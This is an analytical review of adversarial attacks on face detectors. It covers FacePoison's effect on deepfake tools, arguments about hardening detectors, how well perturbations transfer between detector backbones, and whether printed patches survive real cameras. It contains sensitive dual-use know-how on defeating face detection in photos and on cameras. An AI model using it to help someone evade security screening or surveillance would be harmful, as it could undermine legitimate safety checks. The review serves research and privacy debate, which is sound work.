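Four of the models can swap any two faces without new training. They take the identity from one photo and the pose, expression and rest of the scene from another. The table gives the results for one of them, SimSwap, averaged over four video collections. The other three models gave similar results.

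| SSIM of the fake, in per cent | RetinaFace | YOLO5Face | PyramidBox | S3FD | DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the identity photo | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| FacePoison in the identity photo | 63.1 | 41.9 | 72.5 | 89.7 | 78.1 |
| Random noise in the scene photo | 88.7 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| FacePoison in the scene photo | 13.8 | 22.2 | 31.0 | 22.8 | 27.0 |

FacePoison does the most damage when it is applied to the scene photo. But Zhu and colleagues want to protect the victim, whose face ends up in a scene with somebody else and who can only treat the identity photo. Treating that photo has a much smaller effect, and with S3FD the fake stays about 90% similar.

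That does not mean the protection failed, because SSIM doesn't measure whether the victim is recognisable. If S3FD detects a piece of wallpaper instead of the victim's face, SimSwap might still produce a clean picture of the scene with a face that belongs to nobody. The SSIM score would then be high even though the victim was safe. A better test would be to use a face matcher to compare the fake with a real photo of the victim, but Zhu and colleagues relied on SSIM.

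The other seven models work only on people they were trained on. When Zhu and colleagues gave treated pictures to trained models, structural similarity (SSIM) was between 11.0% and 41.9%, compared with 95.5% to 97.3% for random noise.

They also tested what happens when a deepfake maker trains a model on treated pictures. For each of three pairs of people, they trained the seven models once on clean images, once on images with random noise and once on images in which FacePoison had treated one of the two people. That made 63 trained models, or 315 when repeated for five detectors. They then tested the trained models on correctly cropped faces. The table shows the lowest and highest score among the seven models.

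| Detector that collected the training faces | SSIM with random noise | SSIM with FacePoison |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 88.7–93.2 | 41.9–71.4 |
| YOLO5Face | 88.9–92.9 | 1.7–77.0 |
| PyramidBox | 88.7–92.9 | 70.6–80.9 |
| S3FD | 88.7–92.8 | 72.5–82.5 |
| DSFD | 88.9–92.9 | 56.7–87.1 |

The damage on the last three detectors is surprisingly modest, since FacePoison brings their F1 scores close to zero. With DSFD, six of the seven models scored above 81%. This may be because the detectors still found many real faces, which is possible even with a near-zero F1. A training set that mixes real faces with false ones may be good enough to learn from. The damage also varied with the footage. On a different collection of videos, with PyramidBox as the detector, FacePoison lowered the scores to between 32.7% and 58.8%.

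The YOLO5Face results are the most dramatic, but they vary more than Zhu and colleagues suggest. Zhu and colleagues attribute the single-digit scores to training on blank images, which fits four of the seven models. Two others scored 70.4% and 77.0%, which is hard to explain if all of the victim's training images were blank.

### How many photos, and how much computing

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of treated training faces and found that SSIM was still around 90% when a fifth of them were treated. Models trained on faces with harmless random noise also scored about 90%, so treating a fifth of the faces seems to achieve almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues present their result as a sign that not every face needs treatment, but it seems more like bad news for users, because most people already have untreated photos online, including ones that friends posted, and a deepfake maker can use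 those.

FacePoison does have an advantage over earlier methods because it does not depend on the deepfake model, since all eleven models need cropped faces. Zhu and colleagues compared it with CMUA and DF-RAP, which add perturbations to disrupt the deepfake model itself. They ran both with default settings against the four models that need no training. When they treated the identity photo, SSIM stayed above 98% for both methods, so neither did much against models it was not designed for. However, FacePoison cannot stop software that edits a face in place or generates a whole new one, because that software does not start by detecting a face.

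The main obstacle for video is computing time. Computing a new perturbation for every frame took an average of 7.47 seconds a frame on one consumer graphics card. VideoFacePoison, which moves a perturbation along with the face, took 0.27 seconds. At those rates, a one-minute video at 30 frames a second would take about 8 minutes instead of 3.7 hours. But the faster attack is weaker, leaving face detection with an average F1 of 34.5% instead of 5.5%. If recall is also about a third, a deepfake maker could still get around 600 usable faces from that video.

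### Published photos cannot adapt

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* against the whole idea of protecting people by altering their photos. They studied two tools, Fawkes and LowKey, which slightly change a user's pictures before upload. The tools target companies that collect pictures from the web to build face matchers. A matcher trained on the altered pictures should associate the user with misleading features and so fail to recognise her in an ordinary photo from a security camera.

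Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there will be no arms race between users and collectors, because users can't change photos that have already been collected. A user alters a photo once, before publishing it, while the collector can keep a copy and switch to new software at any time. Faces change slowly enough that a matcher trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. The alteration therefore has to work against every future matcher, while the collector needs only one that resists it. If users switch to a better tool, the collector can ignore their new photos and keep using the old ones.

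They tested this on pictures of 530 celebrities. A collector who knows about the tools can run a public set of faces through them and train a matcher to treat a person's altered and unaltered pictures alike. A matcher trained this way accurately identified users of either tool. Even a collector who has never heard of the tools can wait for a newer matcher that defeats them. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against MagFace, a matcher from March 2021. LowKey came out in January 2021 and failed against a matcher built on CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released that same month.

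Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that such tools create "a false sense of security". Someone who would otherwise have kept her pictures offline may publish them because she trusts the tool, and end up with less privacy than before. They think users' only real hope is legislation.

These experiments are about matchers, but most of the argument also applies to detectors. A FacePoison photo can't be changed once it is online either, and replacing a detector is easier than replacing a matcher, because the collector only has to run a different program over the stored files. Once any detector has found the face, the collector can keep the crop. The replacement doesn't have to be new, since FacePoison has difficulty with older detectors such as Dlib's. A deepfake maker who wants one person's face could also crop a few hundred photos by hand, though a company collecting millions of faces could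 not.

A newer matcher resisted Fawkes, but that doesn't prove that the next detector will resist FacePoison. If new detectors keep using the old backbones, a perturbation could stay effective for longer than the ones Radiya-Dixit and colleagues studied. The history of CV Dazzle, however, is not encouraging. Viola-Jones fell out of use in security systems between about 2013 and 2016, and Harvey has advised people against using the first five looks since 2016. He released two new looks for neural networks in 2020, but they can't help anyone whose picture was already online wearing an old one.

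A person who wears makeup or a patch past a camera has an advantage over one who publishes a photo. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that in this kind of attack the operator has to commit to a defence first, and the wearer can adapt to it. The advantage holds at an entry gate that makes the decision on the spot. It shrinks if the operator keeps the recording, because the operator can search it again years later with a better detector, and the person in it can no longer change the patch she wore.

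Zhu and colleagues argue that defences against deepfakes are useful even after somebody breaks them, because they make forgeries harder to produce. This is a reasonable argument for using FacePoison against bulk collection, where a little extra work on each photo adds up. The argument is much weaker when a determined person has a single target.

### Hardening helps the gate and the scraper alike

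The security and privacy views conflict over whether researchers should make face detectors harder to attack. A border agency wants detectors that withstand attacks, while someone who alters her photos to evade detection wants the detectors run on them to stay weak. If researchers publish a hardened detector, the border agency can install it, but so can a company that scrapes social media or a person who makes deepfakes.

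In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) explain that software can't resolve this by itself because a masked protester and a masked bank robber pose the same problem for a face recognition system. They note that security researchers call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, even if that person is a democracy activist or an academic checking the system for bias. When the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme to make machine learning safe from deception, they objected that DARPA never said "safe from whom". They consider some attacks desirable, including EqualAIs, a tool that makes faces in a photo harder to detect. Photographers could use it to publish pictures of a protest without exposing the protesters to automatic identification.

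Albert and colleagues also worry that an arms race could leave protesters under closer surveillance than they were at the start. In their scenario, protesters wear masks, and the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters turn to specially patterned clothing, and the state hardens its models against it. When the protesters try 3D-printed glasses, the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit that the example may sound far-fetched. It is an argument about incentives and isn't based on a case in which a government took all these steps.

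They propose that companies selling the software refuse customers with poor human rights records, and that they not help clients harden systems against people who are resisting abuse. They took these ideas from efforts to control commercial spyware, where they acknowledge that voluntary rules have had limited success in stopping abuse.

The conflict is sharper for some defences than for others. If a border agency trains its own detector and keeps the weights secret, a scraper gains nothing from it directly, although the training method may spread. Guards who stop anyone with a strange pattern on their cheeks, and alarms for missing faces, help only the gate's operator. A program that removes invisible perturbations from image files is mostly useful to the scraper, because people who walk through a gate can't edit the camera's files. The conflict is sharpest over general robustness, meaning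 a public detector that withstands perturbations of any kind.

### Doubts about the danger

Sceptics argue first that attackers usually lack the access they need. Even Ma and colleagues, who take the threat seriously, concede that attackers can rarely edit a camera's images and that companies seldom disclose how their detectors work.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) calls white-box attacks "generally impractical" because anyone with the access they require probably has an easier way to do harm. In one of its examples, an intruder who could alter a medical scan so that software misses a cancer could instead change the patient's record. The equivalent for a surveillance camera would be to delete the recording.

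Another argument is that real attackers use simpler methods. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), whose authors have assessed the security of deployed systems, describes adversarial examples as "not the only method available to attackers" and says it is unclear how the usual research assumptions apply to vision systems in use. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud in China in which criminals stole people's photos, animated them with deepfake software and got past a government system that used face recognition to validate invoices. They obtained $77 million. Attacking the face detector would not have helped them, because the system had to detect a face.

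Network intrusion researchers have reached a similar conclusion about their own field. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point. This evidence is only suggestive for faces, because technical rules limit what an attacker can change in network traffic but not in a face patch.

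Sceptics also question whether changes to an image need to be invisible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, wrote that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Those papers assume that an attacker starts from a given image and may change it only slightly. Someone who disguises himself for a camera has no such limit and can wear a mask that makes him look like anybody, as long as it doesn't arouse suspicion. This criticism applies to FacePoison as a security threat but hardly applies to it as a privacy tool, because a user who posts holiday photos does start from a given image, controls the file, and wants the picture to look unchanged.

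Another problem with a visible patch is that guards can see it. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed sticker worn on a hat to evade face recognition, and argue that it may draw more attention than the wearer's face would have. They list it as an attack on face detection, although its target was the matcher ArcFace. The objection applies to attacks on both detectors and matchers, but only where somebody is watching, and many cameras have no guard monitoring them.

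### What hardening is worth

Raff and colleagues put their case in a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that hardening costs. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the hardened model gets attacks wrong no more often than anything else. The two models then have the same expected cost when

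$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = \big[c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p\big](1-A+z)$$

The simplified version that they print has lost a factor of $z$. Solving the original equation gives

$$z = \frac{c_a\, p\, A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\, p}$$

Hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than this, even before counting the extra expense of training. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the formula reduces to $z = pA$. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the limit is 0.95 percentage points.

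Attacks on a real camera would probably be much rarer. If one face in 10,000 is an attack and a successful attack is as bad as an ordinary error, the limit falls to about 0.01 points, and almost no hardened model is worth using. At a border, though, letting a wanted person through is worse than an ordinary error. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit rises to 8.6 points. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that sceptics and security researchers can accept the same formula and disagree about its inputs.

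Raff and colleagues rate evasion by attackers with partial or no knowledge of the model as realistic, though they note that such attacks succeed much less often than white-box ones. They also make exceptions to their argument that the danger is small for banks, governments and companies that supply governments, which have determined opponents and a lot to lose. Border control and police watchlists fall under those exceptions, so the argument gives a shop, but not a border agency, good reason not to pay for a hardened detector.

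### Where the facts would decide

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether a protester's anonymity matters more than a police search. Much of it depends on facts, especially whether an attack computed on one detector works on another. Neither a person avoiding a camera nor a user treating her photos knows which detector will be used. The deepfake tests don't show whether attacks transfer, because Zhu and colleagues tested each perturbation on the detector they had computed it for. If attacks rarely transfer, the sceptics are right about most attackers, and FacePoison protects people only from deepfake makers who use the expected detector.

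The camera matters mainly for security, where a patch has to work after printing, from various distances and angles, and in any available light. A treated photo has to survive compression and resizing by social media platforms, but it never passes through a camera again.

Security researchers and sceptics also disagree about what the rest of the system does when a detector fails. An attack that works perfectly on the detector may achieve little if a guard, an alarm or a second camera usually detects the failure. If the failure goes undetected, even an attack that works half the time is a serious problem for a watchlist.

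The questions about defences are how well they work and how much they reduce accuracy, which is the $z$ in the formula above. An effective way to harden detectors with little loss of accuracy would help a border agency and would make FacePoison useless wherever collectors adopted it. If hardening greatly reduces accuracy or is easy to get around, users keep some protection for their photos, and the agency has to rely on guards and alarms.

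## Whether an attack made on one detector works on another

An attacker who doesn't know which detector she faces can send it trial images and see what it returns, but this takes a lot of images. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) mentions an attack on object detectors that needed over 30,000 queries, which the owner could easily notice. Someone walking past a police camera can't query it, and someone who uploads a photo never sees what a scraper's software detects in it, so both have to rely on an attack made on one detector transferring to another.

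If attacks usually transfer, any public detector can stand in for the secret one, and keeping a detector secret gives its operator little protection.

### Why disturbed features should transfer

Zhu and colleagues expect attacks on features to transfer well because a network's final outputs are too specific to that network. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues had already measured this in image classifiers in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020). They used three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and attached small classifiers, called probes, to a series of layers in each network. A probe estimates from one layer's features how likely the image is to show, for example, a fire truck. To make a network mistake an owl for a fire truck, the attack changes the pixels until the features at a chosen layer look like those of a fire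 truck.

The probes also show how far an attack reaches inside a network. Inkawhich and colleagues define the disruption at layer $l$ as

$$p\big(\text{target} \mid f_l(x+\delta)\big) - p\big(\text{target} \mid f_l(x)\big)$$

where $f_l(x)$ stands for the features that layer $l$ computes from image $x$, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $p$ is the probe's estimate. If the estimate for "fire truck" rises from 0.01 to 0.81, the disruption is 0.8.

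Inkawhich and colleagues measured disruption in the network they computed the attack on (the source) and in the other networks they tried it on (the targets). Attacks on the source's output layer disrupted its last layers most, but often not the target's last layers. Attacks on a layer a little past the middle of the source transferred best, and they disrupted features throughout both networks. The researchers think the earlier layers learn what any network needs for the task, while the later ones adapt this to one network's own way of producing an answer. In support, they found that the probes' answers began to match the network's final answer much more closely just after the best layer for transfer.

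The same group then attacked several layers together. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, report these results for perturbations computed on the classifier ResNet-50 and tested on another, DenseNet-121:

| What the attack targets | Any wrong answer (%) | The chosen wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 44.7 | 3.0 |
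| One feature layer | 90.3 | 19.4 |
| Five feature layers | 94.2 | 38.6 |
| Five feature layers and the output | 90.9 | 57.9 |

FacePoison does not aim for a particular mistake, so the column for any wrong answer is the closer comparison. Attacking one feature layer doubles the error rate, and attacking the output along with the five layers gives a slightly lower rate than attacking the five layers alone. Making a limited number of queries to the target helps further, with 2,000 queries raising the success rate for the chosen wrong answer from 57.9% to 92.9%.

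These classifiers were all trained on the same photographs, but a company may train its detector on pictures nobody else has. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore also trained a source network and a target network on separate photographs, with ten of fifteen categories in common. The attack on five layers and the output still caused errors on 77.0% of images, compared with 81.8% when both networks were trained on the same set. Private training data seems to be a weak defence if the tasks are similar.

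### FacePoison on five face detectors

Zhu and colleagues used Ada-DIM++, their fullest version of FacePoison, to test whether attacks transfer between face detectors. In the table, the column headings name the detector they used to compute the perturbations, and the rows name the detector they ran on the perturbed images. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

| Target | Clean images | From RetinaFace | From YOLO5Face | From PyramidBox | From S3FD | From DSFD |
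|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 94.0 | 0.6 | 84.2 | 76.8 | 66.9 | 70.6 |
| YOLO5Face | 98.4 | 89.8 | 0.3 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| PyramidBox | 98.7 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 0.4 | 20.9 | 11.3 |
| S3FD | 98.0 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| DSFD | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 2.9 | 16.5 | 5.0 |

Attacks made on any one of PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD also work well on the other two, reducing F1 to between 2.9% and 20.9%. Perturbations made on PyramidBox even lower DSFD's F1 more than those made on DSFD itself. Attacks from these three detectors have a much weaker effect on RetinaFace and YOLO5Face, whose F1 stays between 66.9% and 77.3%. Attacks made on RetinaFace and YOLO5Face have almost no effect on the other three, whose F1 stays within two points of its value on clean images.

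Even in the best of the weak results, 66.9%, the attack may not have hidden any faces. RetinaFace would get that score if it found half of the faces with no false boxes, or if it found every face and added about one false box for each.

### Small sources or a shared backbone

Zhu and colleagues suggest that attacks made on RetinaFace and YOLO5Face fail on the other three detectors because those two are lightweight by comparison. But PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD also share the VGG16 backbone, which could explain why attacks transfer so easily among them. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* that perturbations from UEA, an earlier attack that also corrupts features, are likely to work on any detector with the same backbone.

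A shared backbone can't explain all the results in the table. When attacks are transferred between PyramidBox and RetinaFace, F1 drops by 17 points in one direction and by one point in the other, even though the difference in backbones is the same both ways. The size of the detector the attack was made on could account for this.

Size doesn't explain all the results, however. PyramidBox is a large detector, but its perturbations leave RetinaFace at 76.8% while reducing DSFD to 2.9%. Attacks also barely transfer between RetinaFace and YOLO5Face, even though both are light. The most plausible explanation is that attacks transfer almost fully between detectors that share a backbone, and that size affects how well they transfer between detectors that don't.

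Evidence from classifiers supports the view that the backbone matters. Inkawhich and colleagues computed output-level attacks on a growing set of networks, and success usually rose most when they added a network related to the target. Against VGG16, for example, it jumped when they added VGG19. The same pattern fits the black-box attack by Li, Yang and colleagues, who used four detectors as sources and degraded three others built on the same kinds of backbone. Zhu and colleagues used one source at a time, so an attacker who combines sources with different backbones could probably get better results than those in their table.

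Tests on classifiers also suggest that large networks don't always make good sources. In the single-layer tests by Inkawhich and colleagues, VGG19 was the worst source, even though it has about 144 million weights and DenseNet-121 has about 8 million. Attacks made on VGG19 produced the chosen wrong answer in other networks only 2.3% of the time, compared with 18% for ResNet-50 and 34% for DenseNet-121. VGG networks don't seem to be good sources in general, which makes it more likely that the VGG16 face detectors are vulnerable to each other's attacks because of what they share.

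In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) report what at first looks like strong evidence that a detector's size affects how well attacks transfer. They attacked YOLOv8, a detector of everyday objects that comes in five sizes, and measured mean average precision (mAP), the average precision averaged over object categories. Perturbations computed on the smallest version lowered the largest version's mAP from 40.0 to 29.5, while those computed on the largest lowered the smallest version's mAP from 25.0 to 1.4.

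However, their method has no fixed distortion bound and changes the image more when the source model is larger. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, one attacked photo of a bear scored 0.9996 with the smallest version as the source and 0.9436 with the largest. The large model's perturbations may have transferred better only because they were stronger. Small sources can also work well. On a second set of photographs, perturbations from the smallest version lowered the largest version's score from 64.0 to 1.25.

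Their results for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet are easier to interpret. Both have a ResNet-50 backbone, although Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector and RetinaNet is a single-stage one. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN lowered RetinaNet's score from 22.9 to 0.6. The same altered images lowered the largest YOLOv8 only from 40.0 to 14.0, so the amount of distortion can't explain the difference. They also lowered the smallest YOLOv8 from 25.0 to 3.9, which suggests that some small detectors are easy to attack whatever their backbone. That could be another reason why FacePoison affects RetinaFace and YOLO5Face more than the VGG16 detectors when the attack comes from a different backbone.

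### Tests that would separate the two explanations

FacePoison's tests include no large source without VGG16 and no small source with it. Two additions would fill the gap:

| Source | Target | F1 if size decides | F1 if the backbone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy RetinaFace with ResNet-152 | S3FD with VGG16 | Low | High |
| S3FD with a slimmed-down VGG16 | S3FD with VGG16 | High | Low |

The heavy RetinaFace already exists, but someone would have to train the slimmed-down S3FD, using the same faces and training procedure as the full version.

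Detectors with the same backbone may share more than its design. Chow and colleagues note that detector designers often start with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so two VGG16 detectors may also have the same starting weights. Training one S3FD from random weights and testing it with perturbations made on an ordinary S3FD would show how much shared starting weights matter. PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD also have similar layers on top of VGG16. Some versions of DSFD use ResNet backbones instead, and testing S3FD's perturbations on one of them would show whether similar added layers are enough for an attack to transfer.

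There is weak evidence that the original VGG16 layers help attacks transfer between detectors. Attacks made on PyramidBox transferred best of the three, and there Zhu and colleagues attacked layers 15, 22 and 28, all within the original VGG16. With S3FD and DSFD, the deepest layer they attacked was number 31, which lies beyond VGG16's last convolutional layer. But the detectors differ in other ways too, and Zhu and colleagues compared individual layers only in white-box tests. In the classifiers, the best layer for transfer was not the deepest, so FacePoison's heavy weighting of its deepest layer may not be the best choice against an unknown detector.

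### Attacking what detectors look at

Chen and colleagues looked for a property that detectors share even when their backbones differ. They note that earlier attacks lowered the mAP of black-box detectors by only 5% to 10%, even when the source and target detectors differed only in their backbones. They proposed the relevance map, a heat map showing how much each pixel contributes to a detector's output. Three detectors that recognised the same stop sign had similar maps, which makes sense because they all have to use the pixels that show the sign.

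The calculation starts with relevance values at the detector's outputs and passes them back one layer at a time. For layers whose values are never negative, the rule is

$$R_n^{(l)} = \sum_m \frac{a_n\, w_{nm}^{+}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'}\, w_{n'm}^{+}}\; R_m^{(l+1)}$$

$R_m^{(l+1)}$ is the relevance of unit $m$ in the later layer, $a_n$ is the value of unit $n$ in the earlier layer, and $w_{nm}^{+}$ is the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. A unit with relevance 6 that received 2 from one unit and 1 from another passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second.

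Relevance Attack on Detectors (RAD) changes the image to suppress this map for 20 of the detector's most confident outputs. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on YOLOv3 with a distortion bound of 16 and tested them on eight other detectors of everyday objects. The table gives the mAP of four of them. DAG is an older attack on detector outputs, also computed on YOLOv3.

| Target and backbone | Clean | Resizing and random noise | DAG | RAD |
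|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512, VGG16 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| EfficientDet, EfficientNet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 |

None of the eight targets has YOLOv3's backbone, so an attack can do substantial damage without a shared backbone. RAD does more damage than the output-level attack on every detector in the table. But EfficientDet lost only about a third of its mAP, so the paper's claim that mAP more than halves on all eight targets is too strong. Resizing and random noise alone account for about 9 of the 24 points that Faster R-CNN lost.

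FacePoison's distortion bound of 8 makes it hard to compare with RAD. When Chen and colleagues varied RAD's bound, the damage grew especially fast between 8 and 12. FacePoison might therefore transfer better to RetinaFace and YOLO5Face with a larger bound, but people would also be more likely to notice the changes to a face.

### Transformer-based detectors

The newest of the five detectors in the FacePoison tests dates from 2021. Research on detecting everyday objects gives some idea of how attacks transfer to and from detectors that use transformers. These networks relate distant parts of an image through a mechanism called attention. One such detector, DETR, passes the features from an ordinary backbone through a transformer and needs neither preset anchor boxes nor a merging step.

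Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, computed attacks on four versions of DETR and tested whether they worked on other detectors. An iterative attack similar to BIM, computed on the version with a ResNet-50 backbone, lowered that version's average precision from 42.0 to 9.5 points. The same attack caused losses 6% to 9% larger in the other three versions. Faster R-CNN lost only about 18 points, 55% as much as the attacked version, even though it also had a ResNet-50 backbone.

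An attack may not transfer fully even between detectors with the same type of backbone. DETR with the deeper ResNet-101 was more vulnerable to this attack than Faster R-CNN with the matching ResNet-50. One likely reason is that the attack targeted DETR's class predictions, which depend on the transformer as well as the backbone. An attack on the backbone's features might transfer differently, but Nazeri and colleagues did not test one.

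The paper describes transfer from DETR to Faster R-CNN as limited and suggests that running several different detectors together could reduce the damage. But "limited" understates the problem for an operator, because on a set of street scenes Faster R-CNN lost 72% to 106% as much performance as the DETR models the attack was made on.

Pham and colleagues tested a detector based on Swin, another transformer design. Perturbations made on the largest YOLOv8 model lowered the Swin detector's mAP from 32.5 to 8.6. This drop of almost three quarters was the smallest proportional loss among their seven targets, so transformers may make transfer harder, but they don't prevent it.

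### Detectors without a neural network

FacePoison has difficulty affecting the older face detector in Dlib, which uses a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network. Zhu and colleagues think an effective perturbation is harder to create for this detector because it has far fewer parameters. They give no scores for it, so how much it resists the attack is unknown.

It is at least as likely that the attack fails on Dlib's detector because that detector has no backbone, so a perturbation that disturbs the learned features of VGG16 would not be expected to affect it. In that case, the detector withstands the attack only because it works differently, and an attack designed for it could still succeed, as CV Dazzle did against Viola-Jones.

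A deepfake maker who switches to an older detector will miss more faces that are turned away or partly covered, since neural detectors handle those better. But someone collecting pictures of one person can keep only the clear frontal portraits.

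## Whether an attack survives the camera

The transfer tests on face detectors all used image files. Zhu and colleagues, for example, gave each detector the exact perturbed pixels they had computed. Someone who uploads a photo has nearly as much control over the pixels, although the platform may compress or resize the file. A person walking past a camera has much less, because the camera produces the pixels and she can change only what is in front of the lens.

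### What distance does to a small perturbation

Ma and colleagues write that limited printer resolution, varying light and viewing angles, and noise from the camera's sensor all alter a printed pattern before it reaches a detector. Distance is especially damaging to an invisible perturbation.

Take a camera that records 1,920 pixels across and covers a 90-degree field of view. A face 15 centimetres wide takes up about 160 pixels at 90 centimetres, 48 pixels at 3 metres and 14 pixels at 10 metres. Now imagine that a woman could print an invisible perturbation on her skin. She computed it from a picture in which her face was 480 pixels wide, and it changes every pixel value by 8, up or down. At 3 metres, each camera pixel covers a block of 10 by 10 perturbation pixels and records their average. If the ups and downs are independent of each other, the size of that average is typically about

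$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{10 \times 10}} = 0.8$$

which is less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Real perturbations have some coarser structure that would survive better than this. Still, averaging does far less harm to a pattern with large areas of strong contrast, which helps explain why attacks on live cameras have mostly used visible patches. Some researchers have tried interfering with the camera using light instead, but Ma and colleagues point out that this takes special equipment and may affect people's eyesight.

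Small perturbations therefore threaten software that searches uploaded photos, such as a police search of social media, but not a live camera unless the attacker can also edit the camera's files. FacePoison's low scores aren't evidence about live cameras, so that evidence has to come from visible patches.

### Small changes fail on the next frame

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) tested how large a change has to be to fool Faster R-CNN detectors for stop signs and faces. Another group had earlier altered stop signs so that a classifier misread cropped pictures of them, but Faster R-CNN still found those signs reliably.

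Lu and colleagues could hide a face from a detector by making a tiny change to a single photo. They call this result "of no practical significance", since a moving camera never takes the same picture twice. They filmed one person's still face in five videos, from different distances and angles, and took 20 frames from each. They computed a single perturbation from three of the videos, used the fourth to decide when to stop, and tested it on the fifth.

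| Size of the change | Faces found in the 60 frames used to compute it | Faces found in 20 frames of a new video |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 16 |
| Medium | 7 | 14 |
| Large | 0 | 1 |

The small change hid the face in every frame it was computed for but in only 4 of the 20 new ones. Only the large change, which visibly altered the face, also worked on the new video. Both tests were digital, with the researchers editing the frames after filming, and involved only one person. The researchers had also raised the detector's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 because they found that it reported faces too readily, and a higher threshold makes a face easier to hide.

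For a physical test, they printed three patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign and filmed it while driving past. A smaller, ordinary stop sign stood nearby for comparison. The table gives the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign.

| Pattern | Digitally edited frames | Printed and filmed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 | 109 of 187 |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 | 77 of 159 |
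| Third, the most extreme | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 | 151 of 205 |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly on edited frames. Once printed, the first two had no clear effect, while the third cut detection to 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the ordinary sign. Lu and colleagues believe that similar conclusions apply to faces, but they didn't print any altered faces.

Small and large changes may work in different ways. A small change depends on many tiny numerical effects adding up inside the network, and almost any disturbance of the image upsets the sum. A large change gives the network a pattern that it can still recognise from a new angle. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits both tables.

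Lu and colleagues also tried patterns that covered only part of a face. These failed completely, even with extreme changes, and they concluded that the way a detector predicts boxes may be a natural defence. By 2019, however, two other groups had made confined patterns work.

### A patch for one person and a patch for everyone

Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, attacked the detector that ArcFace's designers had used. MTCNN runs three networks in sequence, and each passes on only the candidates it accepts, so an attacker who makes the first network reject a face doesn't have to fool the other two. The researchers had white-box access and filmed people wearing printed patterns at close, middle and longer range. They set MTCNN's three confidence thresholds to the commonly used values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7.

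They concluded that the attack works in front of a real camera, but the patterns did not transfer well to people whose pictures they had not used in the calculation. An attacker would need to know the detector and compute a pattern for her own face.

In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019), Yang, Wei and colleagues looked for a single patch that would hide anyone's face from a detector. They pasted patches digitally onto faces in the WIDER FACE benchmark and did not print any, so they tested whether a patch works on different people but not whether it still works when photographed. The table gives precision and recall in per cent on the benchmark's easy images, counting only boxes with a confidence above 0.99.

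| What covers part of the face | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0 | 73.4 |
| Random noise | 99.1 | 54.9 |
| An ordinary photo of another face (three photos) | 51.8–98.4 | 30.2–39.5 |
| A computed patch, starting from noise | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| A computed patch meant to avoid false boxes | 98.2 | 20.6 |

With such a strict threshold, the detector misses over a quarter of the easy faces even without an attack. Random noise lowers recall by another 18.5 points just by covering part of each face. With the computed patch, the detector finds almost none of the faces.

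Precision also collapsed, because the computed patches came to look like faces and the detector reported them as such. This happened whether the calculation started from noise or from a picture of a lemon, a bottle or a parachute, and it happened with several backbones and four kinds of detector.

Yang and colleagues attribute the face-like patches to their first method, which lowered the scores of the many candidates that closely overlapped the real face but ignored candidates on the patch itself, so a patch was not penalized for looking like a face. When they included high-scoring candidates on the patch, the patches stopped looking like faces and precision returned to 98.2%. Recall was then 20.6%, so hiding a face without adding a false one is harder than hiding the face alone.

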